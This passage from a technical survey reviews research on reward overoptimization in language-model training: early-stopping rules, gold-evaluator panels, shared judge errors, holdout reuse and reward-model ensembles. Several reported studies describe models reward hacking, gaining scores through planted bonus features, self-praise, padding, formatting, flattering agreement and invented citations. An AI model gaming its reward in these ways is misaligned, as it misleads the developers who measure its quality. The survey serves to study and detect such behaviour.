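*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the patience rule to a simulated computing cluster that trains models for many customers. Each simulation had 200 jobs, and about 80% of them trained a model against a reward model. In 60% of these jobs, true quality peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising to the end. The scheduler evaluated the reward-model jobs after every 15% of the run and stopped a job after two consecutive declines.

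With these settings, the rule caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing. It also stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs. That figure includes jobs not trained against a reward model, which rarely show declines. Among healthy jobs that were trained against one, the rate was about 2.3%.

Accuracy depended heavily on noise. The second column below is an added calculation of how many pass-or-fail checks would produce each noise level at a pass rate near 50%.

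| Noise in each score | Checks per evaluation | Stops that were correct | Overoptimizing jobs caught | Other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 278 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The rule does fairly well with 100 checks per evaluation because the simulated declines are large, from 0.10 to 0.30. Smaller declines would require many more checks.

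About 92 jobs per simulation were overoptimizing. With a patience of 1, the rule stopped 127 jobs, so at least 35 of the stops were mistakes. With a patience of 3, it stopped only 57 and missed at least 35 that were overoptimizing. With a patience of 4, it stopped two, because a job that peaks 55% to 75% of the way through has few evaluations left after the peak. Patience and the spacing between evaluations therefore have to be chosen together.

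Evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, compared with 9.9% at the standard spacing and 0.7% when evaluations were 30% apart. These results don't include false-alarm rates. Some of the extra saving may have come from stopping healthy jobs, since more frequent evaluations make it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a decline.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that used no quality scores and stopped a job when its training loss levelled off. It caught only 38.3% of the overoptimizing jobs, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in healthy jobs too.

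All of these results come from artificial curves, for which the simulator supplied the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs. They also simulate the score as true quality plus independent noise, whereas a real benchmark may have a systematic bias that grows during training.

### Which score to watch

*Critical-State RL* contains a small model of what happens when a developer applies the patience rule to the wrong score. In it, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, let training increase a single number x, starting from 0. The score used for training, called the surrogate, and the true reward are

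surrogate = 1 − e^(−x)

true reward = 1 − e^(−x) − cx

The proxy always rises but gradually levels off. The term cx represents side effects that the proxy leaves out. With c = 0.15, true reward peaks at x = 1.90, around step 10. The 400 runs of the model used a patience of 4 and noise of 0.02 in each score.

| Score watched | Average step | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9.2 | 0.560 |
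| Surrogate | 19.0 | 0.547 |
| None, run to step 60 | 60 | 0.449 |

The highest possible true reward is 0.565, so watching the surrogate reduced true reward very little, even though the run went on for twice as long. This is partly because true reward is nearly flat around its peak, as in the illustrative curve for KL budgets.

The other reason is luck. The surrogate never falls, so a developer with exact scores would never stop. But between steps 10 and 60 it rises by only 0.0024 per step on average, so noise of 0.02 soon makes progress appear to have stalled. More accurate measurements of the surrogate would therefore make the result worse.

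The stopping point also doesn't depend on the side effects, because the surrogate doesn't depend on c. With c = 0.08, true reward peaks at step 22 and the surrogate rule stops at nearly the right time. With c = 0.45, true reward peaks at about 0.19 at step 2. Stopping around step 19 would leave it near −0.2, worse than not training at all.

If the scores were pass rates near 50%, getting noise of 0.02 would take 625 checks per evaluation. In the original example, using those checks to measure true reward gains only 0.013, but with c = 0.45 it would prevent a serious failure.

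Chen and colleagues saw a similar disagreement in real training runs. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to handle requests that need a temporarily missing software tool. On held-out examples similar to the training data, the model's score rose from 0.602 to a maximum of 0.718 at step 35. On a public benchmark of the same skill, its score peaked at 0.545 at step 15 and was lower at later checkpoints. Each benchmark score came from one evaluation, so the exact step of that peak is uncertain.

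In another run, with a 26-billion-parameter model, accuracy on examples similar to the training data rose from 0.40 to 0.80. Between steps 25 and 45, however, the model's average on three types of multi-turn task fell from 0.593 to 0.556, while the full benchmark score stayed between 59.2% and 60.2%. Each measure would have led a developer to a different conclusion about when to stop.

### A rule that guarantees no fall

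The patience rule detects a fall after it has happened. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a rule that stops training before any fall can begin. It doesn't require true scores during training, but the developer must know how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

#### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The rule applies to a system that moves between a finite number of situations and chooses from a finite number of actions in each. A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less than earlier ones. This list of numbers is a point in a space with many dimensions. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, so it is a list of the same length. The policy's total reward is the sum of the products of the matching entries in the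 two lists.

Geometrically, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never acts at random. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and total reward rises as the policy moves in that direction. The distance between the proxy and the true reward is measured by the angle θ between their directions, after removing any part of the rewards that can't affect the ranking of policies. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

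Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it follows the proxy's direction exactly, so true reward also rises if θ is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower true reward, so overoptimization can begin here. Training changes direction again at each further face it reaches.

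#### The stopping condition

The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ · sin θ

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward list after the removal described above, and it is also the fastest possible gain per unit of distance. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but its theorem is correct.

1. Let φ be the angle between the next move and the proxy's direction. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is ‖R‖ · cos φ, so training continues only while cos φ is at least sin θ. This means that φ is at most 90° − θ.
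2. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's. Its angle to the next move is therefore at most φ + θ, which is at most 90°.
3. A move at 90° or less to the true reward's direction cannot lower true reward.

When training always takes the steepest route, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so once the stopping condition is met, it stays met at every later step. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case result along the path, over all true rewards of a given size within the assumed angle of the proxy. If training doesn't always take the steepest route, the rule still prevents any fall in true reward, but it may stop training at a worse point.

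If θ is 30°, the developer stops when the proxy's rate of gain drops below half its maximum. If training reaches a face and has to turn 70° away from the proxy's direction, the rate drops to 34% and the run ends. Continuing would do harm if the true reward is 100° from the new direction, but would bring a large gain if it is only 40° away. The rule stops training in both cases because θ doesn't distinguish between them.

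#### The cost in reward and ground truth

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as grids and random networks of up to about a thousand situations. They mixed pairs of random reward functions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, so they could calculate the angle exactly. The rule prevented a fall in true reward every time.

Early stopping lost between about 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. The average loss was smallest on random networks, where the median was close to zero, and largest on grids with a cliff to avoid. Without early stopping, true reward fell in only 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, stopping early could not improve the result and often made it worse. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

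The guarantee also depends on the developer's upper bound for θ. If the angle exceeds that bound, true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way a reward model was trained, or directly from an expensive source such as expert judgement. The first method still relies on earlier ground truth, because a bound based on the amount of training data assumes the data reflect the true reward.

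Estimating the angle can be harder than estimating the correlation used for chi-squared penalties, because the angle gives rare outputs as much weight as common ones. In the three-output example from the first section, the correlation on ordinary outputs is 0.88. But if we treat the three answers as the available actions, the angle between proxy and true quality is 90°, because answer C counts as much as A or B, although the model gives it only 2% of the time. The rule would reject the move from the reference policy to best-of-4, even though that move raises true quality by 0.10.

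This makes the rule impractical for language models, which can produce an enormous number of outputs that no expert will see. The distance between policies is also hard to measure at that scale, and estimates from sampled behaviour can be noisy and take a lot of computation.

The condition may be more useful as a signal to collect ground truth. When the proxy's rate of gain drops below the limit, the developer could ask experts about the next change in behaviour and continue if they approve. Karwowski and colleagues propose using their results to decide when more information about the true reward is needed, but explore this only briefly.

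### Looking for the onset with little ground truth

Several methods look for signs that a model has started reward hacking, which means raising its score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy. Because of what Moya and colleagues proved, these methods can't give a general guarantee from the training record alone. They rely on assumptions about what hacking looks like, and testing those assumptions takes ground truth.

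#### Planted biases and an agent that reads logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a test environment with a flaw they had planted. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a friendly closing phrase or self-praise. The first judge's score alone served as the measure of true quality.

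They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. To find when this began, they looked for the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature both exceeded set limits. They repeated this with 12 pairs of limits, took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

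They then gave an AI agent the training logs, which contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the flaw was, and searched the steps in between for the point where it became common.

| Task and planted feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
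| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where hacking emerged gradually. Only two estimates fell outside the reference range, by 11 steps in total. A simpler monitor that examined fixed samples from 16 steps, without comparing them over time, missed three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

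These results don't show how well the agent would work as a stopping rule. It had the complete logs, including many steps after the onset, and a live monitor would have to wait for some of that evidence. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

The reference onset marks the point where roughly 16% to 24% of answers earn the bonus. True quality may peak earlier or later, so the onset isn't a validity threshold either. Five of the researchers labelled whether the planted feature was visible in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from, and pairs of them agreed 85.1% of the time. Their labels didn't cover quality, which an AI judge still measured.

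*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detection signal to stop training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave better results than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 both compared the results and identified the hacking, so this evidence also depends on an AI judge.

#### Predicting the onset before training

The onset in CHERRL varied from step 68 to step 478 with the same model and the same bonus. It can also vary between repeated runs with identical settings, so reusing a stopping point is risky. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured this variation in *SimHack*, using programming tasks with known loopholes. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hacked the tests. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the average error was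 23.5%.

Deng and colleagues' simulator did better, with an error of 11.3%. It tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem, hack it or do something else, and learns from past runs how training changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans on the same set of problems.

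The method saves training runs but still needs labels for the hacking. Deng and colleagues had a detector that could recognize it, but the simulator can't predict the spread of an unknown exploit. Waiting until half of all answers show hacking is also a late time to stop, since the model may have begun to get worse long before then.

#### Separating form from content

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for one common kind of exploit, in which a model gains points through presentation. They make five versions of an output with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They make five more by paraphrasing it or extracting its key information while keeping the format. They then measure how far the judge's score drops in each case and calculate

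format share = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

Their test flags the output if this share is above their threshold of 0.6. In one of their examples of real improvement, the drops were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, a share of 0.35. A weakness of the measure is that the content versions also have to keep the original meaning. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase about the same score, so the content drop may be small even for a good answer.

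Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors and checked the results against 1,200 examples, each labelled by three people. They report that 74.2% of flagged examples were real exploits and that the system found 78.6% of all exploits. Those figures match the best of their eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on the 1,200 examples.

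In runs with ten checkpoints, the system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before the rate at which people preferred the model's outputs fell below 50%, so quality may already have been falling when the alarm came. In the summarization runs, the alarm came from a detector that tracks the correlation between judge scores and human scores. Akter and colleagues say the system needs no new human labels after calibration, but calculating that correlation at a new checkpoint requires human scores for its outputs.

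The human scores also matter for exploits that don't depend on format. The format test alone caught 14.2% of confident false claims, 11.7% of cases where the model flattered the user by agreeing, and 18.3% of invented citations. The correlation detector caught 67% to 71%.

An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), shows how expensive it is to validate such a system. The researchers collected 15,247 training episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. Experts labelled 2,156 of them, and the researchers used these labels both to set the detectors' thresholds and to measure their accuracy. The system found 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. Experts did not label the other 13,091 episodes because it would have cost too much.

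## Held-out gold evaluators

Early stopping needs a score closer to ground truth than the proxy, but experts usually cost too much to provide one at every checkpoint. Developers often use a gold evaluator instead, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did with their larger reward model. They keep it out of training because any score that training optimizes becomes a proxy itself. The evaluator scores a sample of outputs at several levels of optimization pressure, and the developer sets the validity threshold where the average score peaks.

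### Calculating the best n from one set of scores

With best-of-n, a developer can find the threshold without testing each value of n. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Draw outputs from the reference policy and score each one with both the proxy and the gold evaluator.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1, among the outputs for the same prompt. This gives the gold score as a function r(u).
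3. Solve an equation for the n at which average quality stops rising, and round to a whole number.

Average quality under best-of-n is the average of r(u) with the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its slope with respect to n to zero gives the equation:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for outputs that become more likely as n increases and negative for those that become less likely. At the best n, the quality gained from the first group equals the quality lost from the second.

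For example, suppose r(u) = u − 0.25u¹⁰⁰. Quality rises to 0.96 at the 97th percentile and drops to 0.75 at the top. The equation gives n = 23.75, so the developer would use 24. Average quality is 0.50 at n = 1, 0.91 at n = 24, 0.87 at n = 100 and 0.77 at n = 1,000.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy score). The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. For a fixed n, the best λ is where proxy percentile and gold score are no longer correlated, on average, within the weighted pools of n outputs. A third version of best-of-n draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one. It has only one parameter to tune and comes within 0.007 nats of the most efficient trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence.

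Khalaf and colleagues describe the need for true scores as a main limitation, but developers need to collect them only once. The same scored outputs can be used for every n, although the estimates become less precise as n grows. At n = 100, scoring 10,000 randomly chosen outputs gives about as much precision as scoring 200 best-of-100 winners directly, because only the outputs near the top of the ranking affect the estimate much.

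The test on trained proxies used far more gold scores than most developers could afford. A model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million in total. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, took the place of people in scoring the responses and labelling the comparisons used to train the proxies. In some runs, these labels had 25% noise. The test therefore shows that tuning works when the gold evaluator is right by definition.

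### A panel of judges during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model, so the gold evaluator has to score new outputs at every checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight.

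The main model had 7 billion parameters. In each subject, it was trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The gold evaluator was a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the panel graded answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. Each panel member graded all the criteria for an answer in one call, so grading a checkpoint took 900 calls.

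Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. A rate of 40% means the panel unanimously rejects 40% of the newly earned credit.

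| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine with the weak verifier, the rates for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

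The rate can rise even if the model is not exploiting the verifier more. If 60 new credits are deserved and 40 are not, the rate is 40%. If deserved credits then fall to 20 because the model has stopped improving, the rate rises to 67%, even though undeserved credits stay at 40. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar measure for questions about images, but compares each trained model with a fixed starting model, so earlier progress still counts when training stalls. In either case, the threshold has to come from the gold score.

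HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provided a separate check. GPT-4.1, which was neither the verifier nor on the panel, graded 1,000 examples every 50 steps. Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 25% of the gain. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

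Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer left unsaid, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as a related but different concept. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

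#### A cheaper signal from the model's own probabilities

The self-internalization gap is a signal that Mahmoud and colleagues compute without calling any judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of the 300 prompts. They then measure how likely the model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

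The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. For the three model sizes trained on medicine with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score. Stopping at the training verifier's peak, near the end of the run, lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Even a developer who ignored the panel and stopped there would have lost little by the panel's measure, although HealthBench showed a larger decline.

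The gap uses only the model and the rubrics, so the impossibility result by Moya and colleagues applies to it. The gap works if answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed this by having the panel grade those answers. On a new task, a developer would need some gold scores to check the same assumption.

#### When the rubric itself is incomplete

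Neither the panel nor the gap tests the rubric itself, so Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the three panel models to compare answers without a rubric, rating them for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the reference policy on 78.4% without them.

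On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Answers became 2.8 times as long during the run.

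The instructions for the rubric-free comparison may have contributed to the result. They require the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that training had encouraged. The same three models reached opposite verdicts under two sets of instructions, and only human comparisons could settle which is closer to ground truth.

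The location of the threshold in this run therefore depends on the gold evaluator. The model was still close to its best at the end by the panel's rubric score, but it stopped improving around step 350 on HealthBench. It ended up worse than it began in the rubric-free comparison, so the threshold must have come earlier by that measure. The self-internalization gap kept closing to the end, so it did not indicate a threshold.

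### Two judges every 20 steps

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compared a proxy and a gold judge throughout training. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per input token. Every 20 steps, both graded the model's answers to prompts it had not trained on, using rubrics that were also held out of training. With 1,000 medical prompts, a run of 600 steps takes about 30,000 gold gradings.

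For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The decline was steeper in science, where the gold score fell about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. All answers to a prompt share the same reduced rubric within a step, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, where "late average" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

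| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly reduces the harm from training for too long. The science score still fell by 16.4 points with dropout, and in both subjects the full-rubric model at its peak scored higher than the dropout model's late average. A developer who can afford the gold judge gains more by stopping at the right time than by using dropout, which still offers some protection to those who can't. However, nearly all of these comparisons rest on a single run per setting.

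### When a turn in the gold score can mislead

A gold evaluator is also a proxy, though a better one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges on their panel with expert labels on about 3,200 criterion verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy measures for "pass" and "fail" and has a maximum of 100. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement reported between human experts. But the strong training verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test the panel was no better than the verifier it was checking. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured under that verifier may therefore reflect the panel's mistakes.

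The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, and optimized models may write very differently. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that reward models' scores on existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of models optimized against those reward models. They recommend testing on a wide range of responses from many different models.

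Yang and colleagues defend the two-judge method by arguing that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. If the gold judge always scores answers five points too low, its curve shifts down but still peaks at the same step. They therefore look at whether the curves diverge during training and ignore the size of the gap between them.

The argument fails if the bias changes as the model changes. In the illustrative curve for KL budgets, the true gain is d(0.6 − 0.1d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the gold evaluator's error grows in proportion to d.

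| Error in the gold score | Gold score peaks at (nats) | True gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Any constant | 9 | 0.900 |
| +0.1d | 12.25 | 0.875 |
| −0.2d | 4 | 0.800 |
| +0.6d | 36 | 0 |

A small drift reduces the gain only slightly because the curve is flat near its peak. The +0.6d case is serious because the gold evaluator has come to reward the same features as the proxy, so the developer continues until the whole gain has disappeared. A drift in the other direction makes the developer stop too soon, which could happen if a judge penalizes long, heavily formatted answers more than their readers do.

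Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out a bias of this kind, so they looked for other evidence. Late in training, the full-rubric model's answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports a real fall in quality. In science, every late answer from this model also reached the length limit, so some of the fall may come from truncated answers. A run by Mahmoud and colleagues with the same weak verifier further supports the medical result, because scores from GPT-4.1 also rose and then fell. A drifting bias could explain both declines only if two judges from different developers shared it.

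### Errors that judges share

Judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were correct only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree on many of these items, so unanimous verdicts could be more accurate on clearer questions.

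Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel much like the one that Mahmoud and colleagues used, with one model each from the GPT, Claude and Grok families. On 400 pairs of answers, the judges were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

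where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel it gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

This weakens the claim by Mahmoud and colleagues that their exploitation rates are lower bounds. They reason that the measure is conservative because one dissenting panel member is enough to clear a criterion. That holds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. If the three models share an error, they can unanimously reject a correct answer.

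Errors that the gold evaluator shares with the proxy matter most for finding a threshold. Training pushes the model towards whatever the proxy overrates, and if the gold evaluator overrates the same things, both scores rise together. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones, compared with 0.44 among the leading models. A leading model is therefore well suited to detecting a weak proxy's errors. A stronger proxy may share more of the gold evaluator's errors, and a low exploitation rate could then mean either that exploitation is rare or that the evaluator fails to detect it.

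It is unclear how a developer should choose a more independent evaluator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. But among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same across developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model. Having experts check a few outputs on either side of the apparent peak would test for shared errors more directly than adding another AI judge.

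### Reusing the same held-out prompts

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest gold score is optimizing against the gold evaluator, even though the model never trains on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading a reused holdout set can become. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random features, and used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout. A simulated analyst kept only features that correlated with the label in the same direction, by at least one standard deviation, in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier.

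No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new examples, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set. A useless feature passes both checks about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass by luck. Each falsely appears slightly predictive on the holdout set, and together they account for the 13 points above 50%.

Choosing a checkpoint within one run is a milder case, because the gold scores don't affect which checkpoints training produces. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 1,420 prompts are enough to estimate the averages of all 30 checkpoints to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The danger grows when developers use the scores to choose the next run's learning rate, rubrics or dropout fraction, then evaluate that run on the same prompts. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in this way.

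Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each quantity that the analyst wants to check, it does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

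The analyst therefore learns very little about the particular examples in the holdout set. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as the number of large disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* states that ordinary reuse supports only a number of checks proportional to the set's size if each check can depend on earlier results.

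The formal guarantee requires far more data than gold evaluation can provide. With the constants in the proof, checking 30 quantities to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 4.8 million holdout examples, even if the guarantee only has to last until the first large disagreement. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant to be used directly, and much looser ones prevented overfitting in their experiment. Most developers would find it simpler to keep a second set of prompts for the final comparison and not look at its scores before then.

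New prompts remove overfitting to the old prompts, but not to the gold evaluator. If the evaluator overrates confident answers, it will do so on any set of prompts, and a developer who selects for its score will select for confidence. Selection alone exerts limited pressure, since a choice among 30 checkpoints carries at most ln 30 ≈ 3.4 nats of information about the scores. The pressure increases with every design decision that the developer bases on the same evaluator.

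### Changing the judge

Developers may also have to replace a gold evaluator partway through a project, for example if a better model appears or a provider withdraws the old one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested what happens to the scores of the same answers when only the judge changes. Their judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, tested on four datasets.

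Newer or larger judges were often no better. Of 18 comparisons between one judge and the next in its series, only two showed a clear difference after correction for multiple tests, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On one dataset, accuracy was 77.9% with the smallest Qwen3 judge and 76.9% with the largest. No judge was best on all four datasets. Even the latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so developers should randomize the order or score both orders.

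Changing judges during a run can hide a threshold or create a false one. If true quality falls by 0.02 between steps 280 and 300, and the developer switches at step 300 to a judge that scores 0.05 higher, the recorded score will rise by 0.03. If the difference between the judges is constant, the developer can correct for it by having both judges score one saved checkpoint. If it depends on the style of the answers, which training changes, the new judge has to score every earlier checkpoint that the developer wants to compare. Developers therefore need to save the outputs as well as the scores, and changing judges can require as many new gold evaluations as the run has already used.

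## Uncertainty estimates

A gold evaluator helps a developer find one stopping point for a whole set of prompts. But at any level of optimization pressure, a proxy usually scores some outputs reliably and others badly. If each score came with an accurate estimate of its error, the developer could trust scores with small estimated errors and discount those with large ones. Optimization could then continue on familiar outputs and stop on strange ones. The developer would need gold labels only to decide how strong the discount should be, and a few would be enough.

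### Ensembles of reward models

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds tend to give similar scores to answers like those in the data. The data don't determine the scores of unfamiliar answers, so those scores may differ between models.

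Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

- Mean: (1/k) · Σ Rᵢ
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance penalty: mean − λ · (1/k) · Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

The following invented example has three reward models and three answers to one prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
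|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 3.1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one because one model greatly overrates the off-topic answer. The minimum and the variance penalty rank the sound answer higher. But all three rules rank the padded answer above both, because every model overrates it by about the same amount. No value of λ can correct this, since the sound and padded answers have the same variance.

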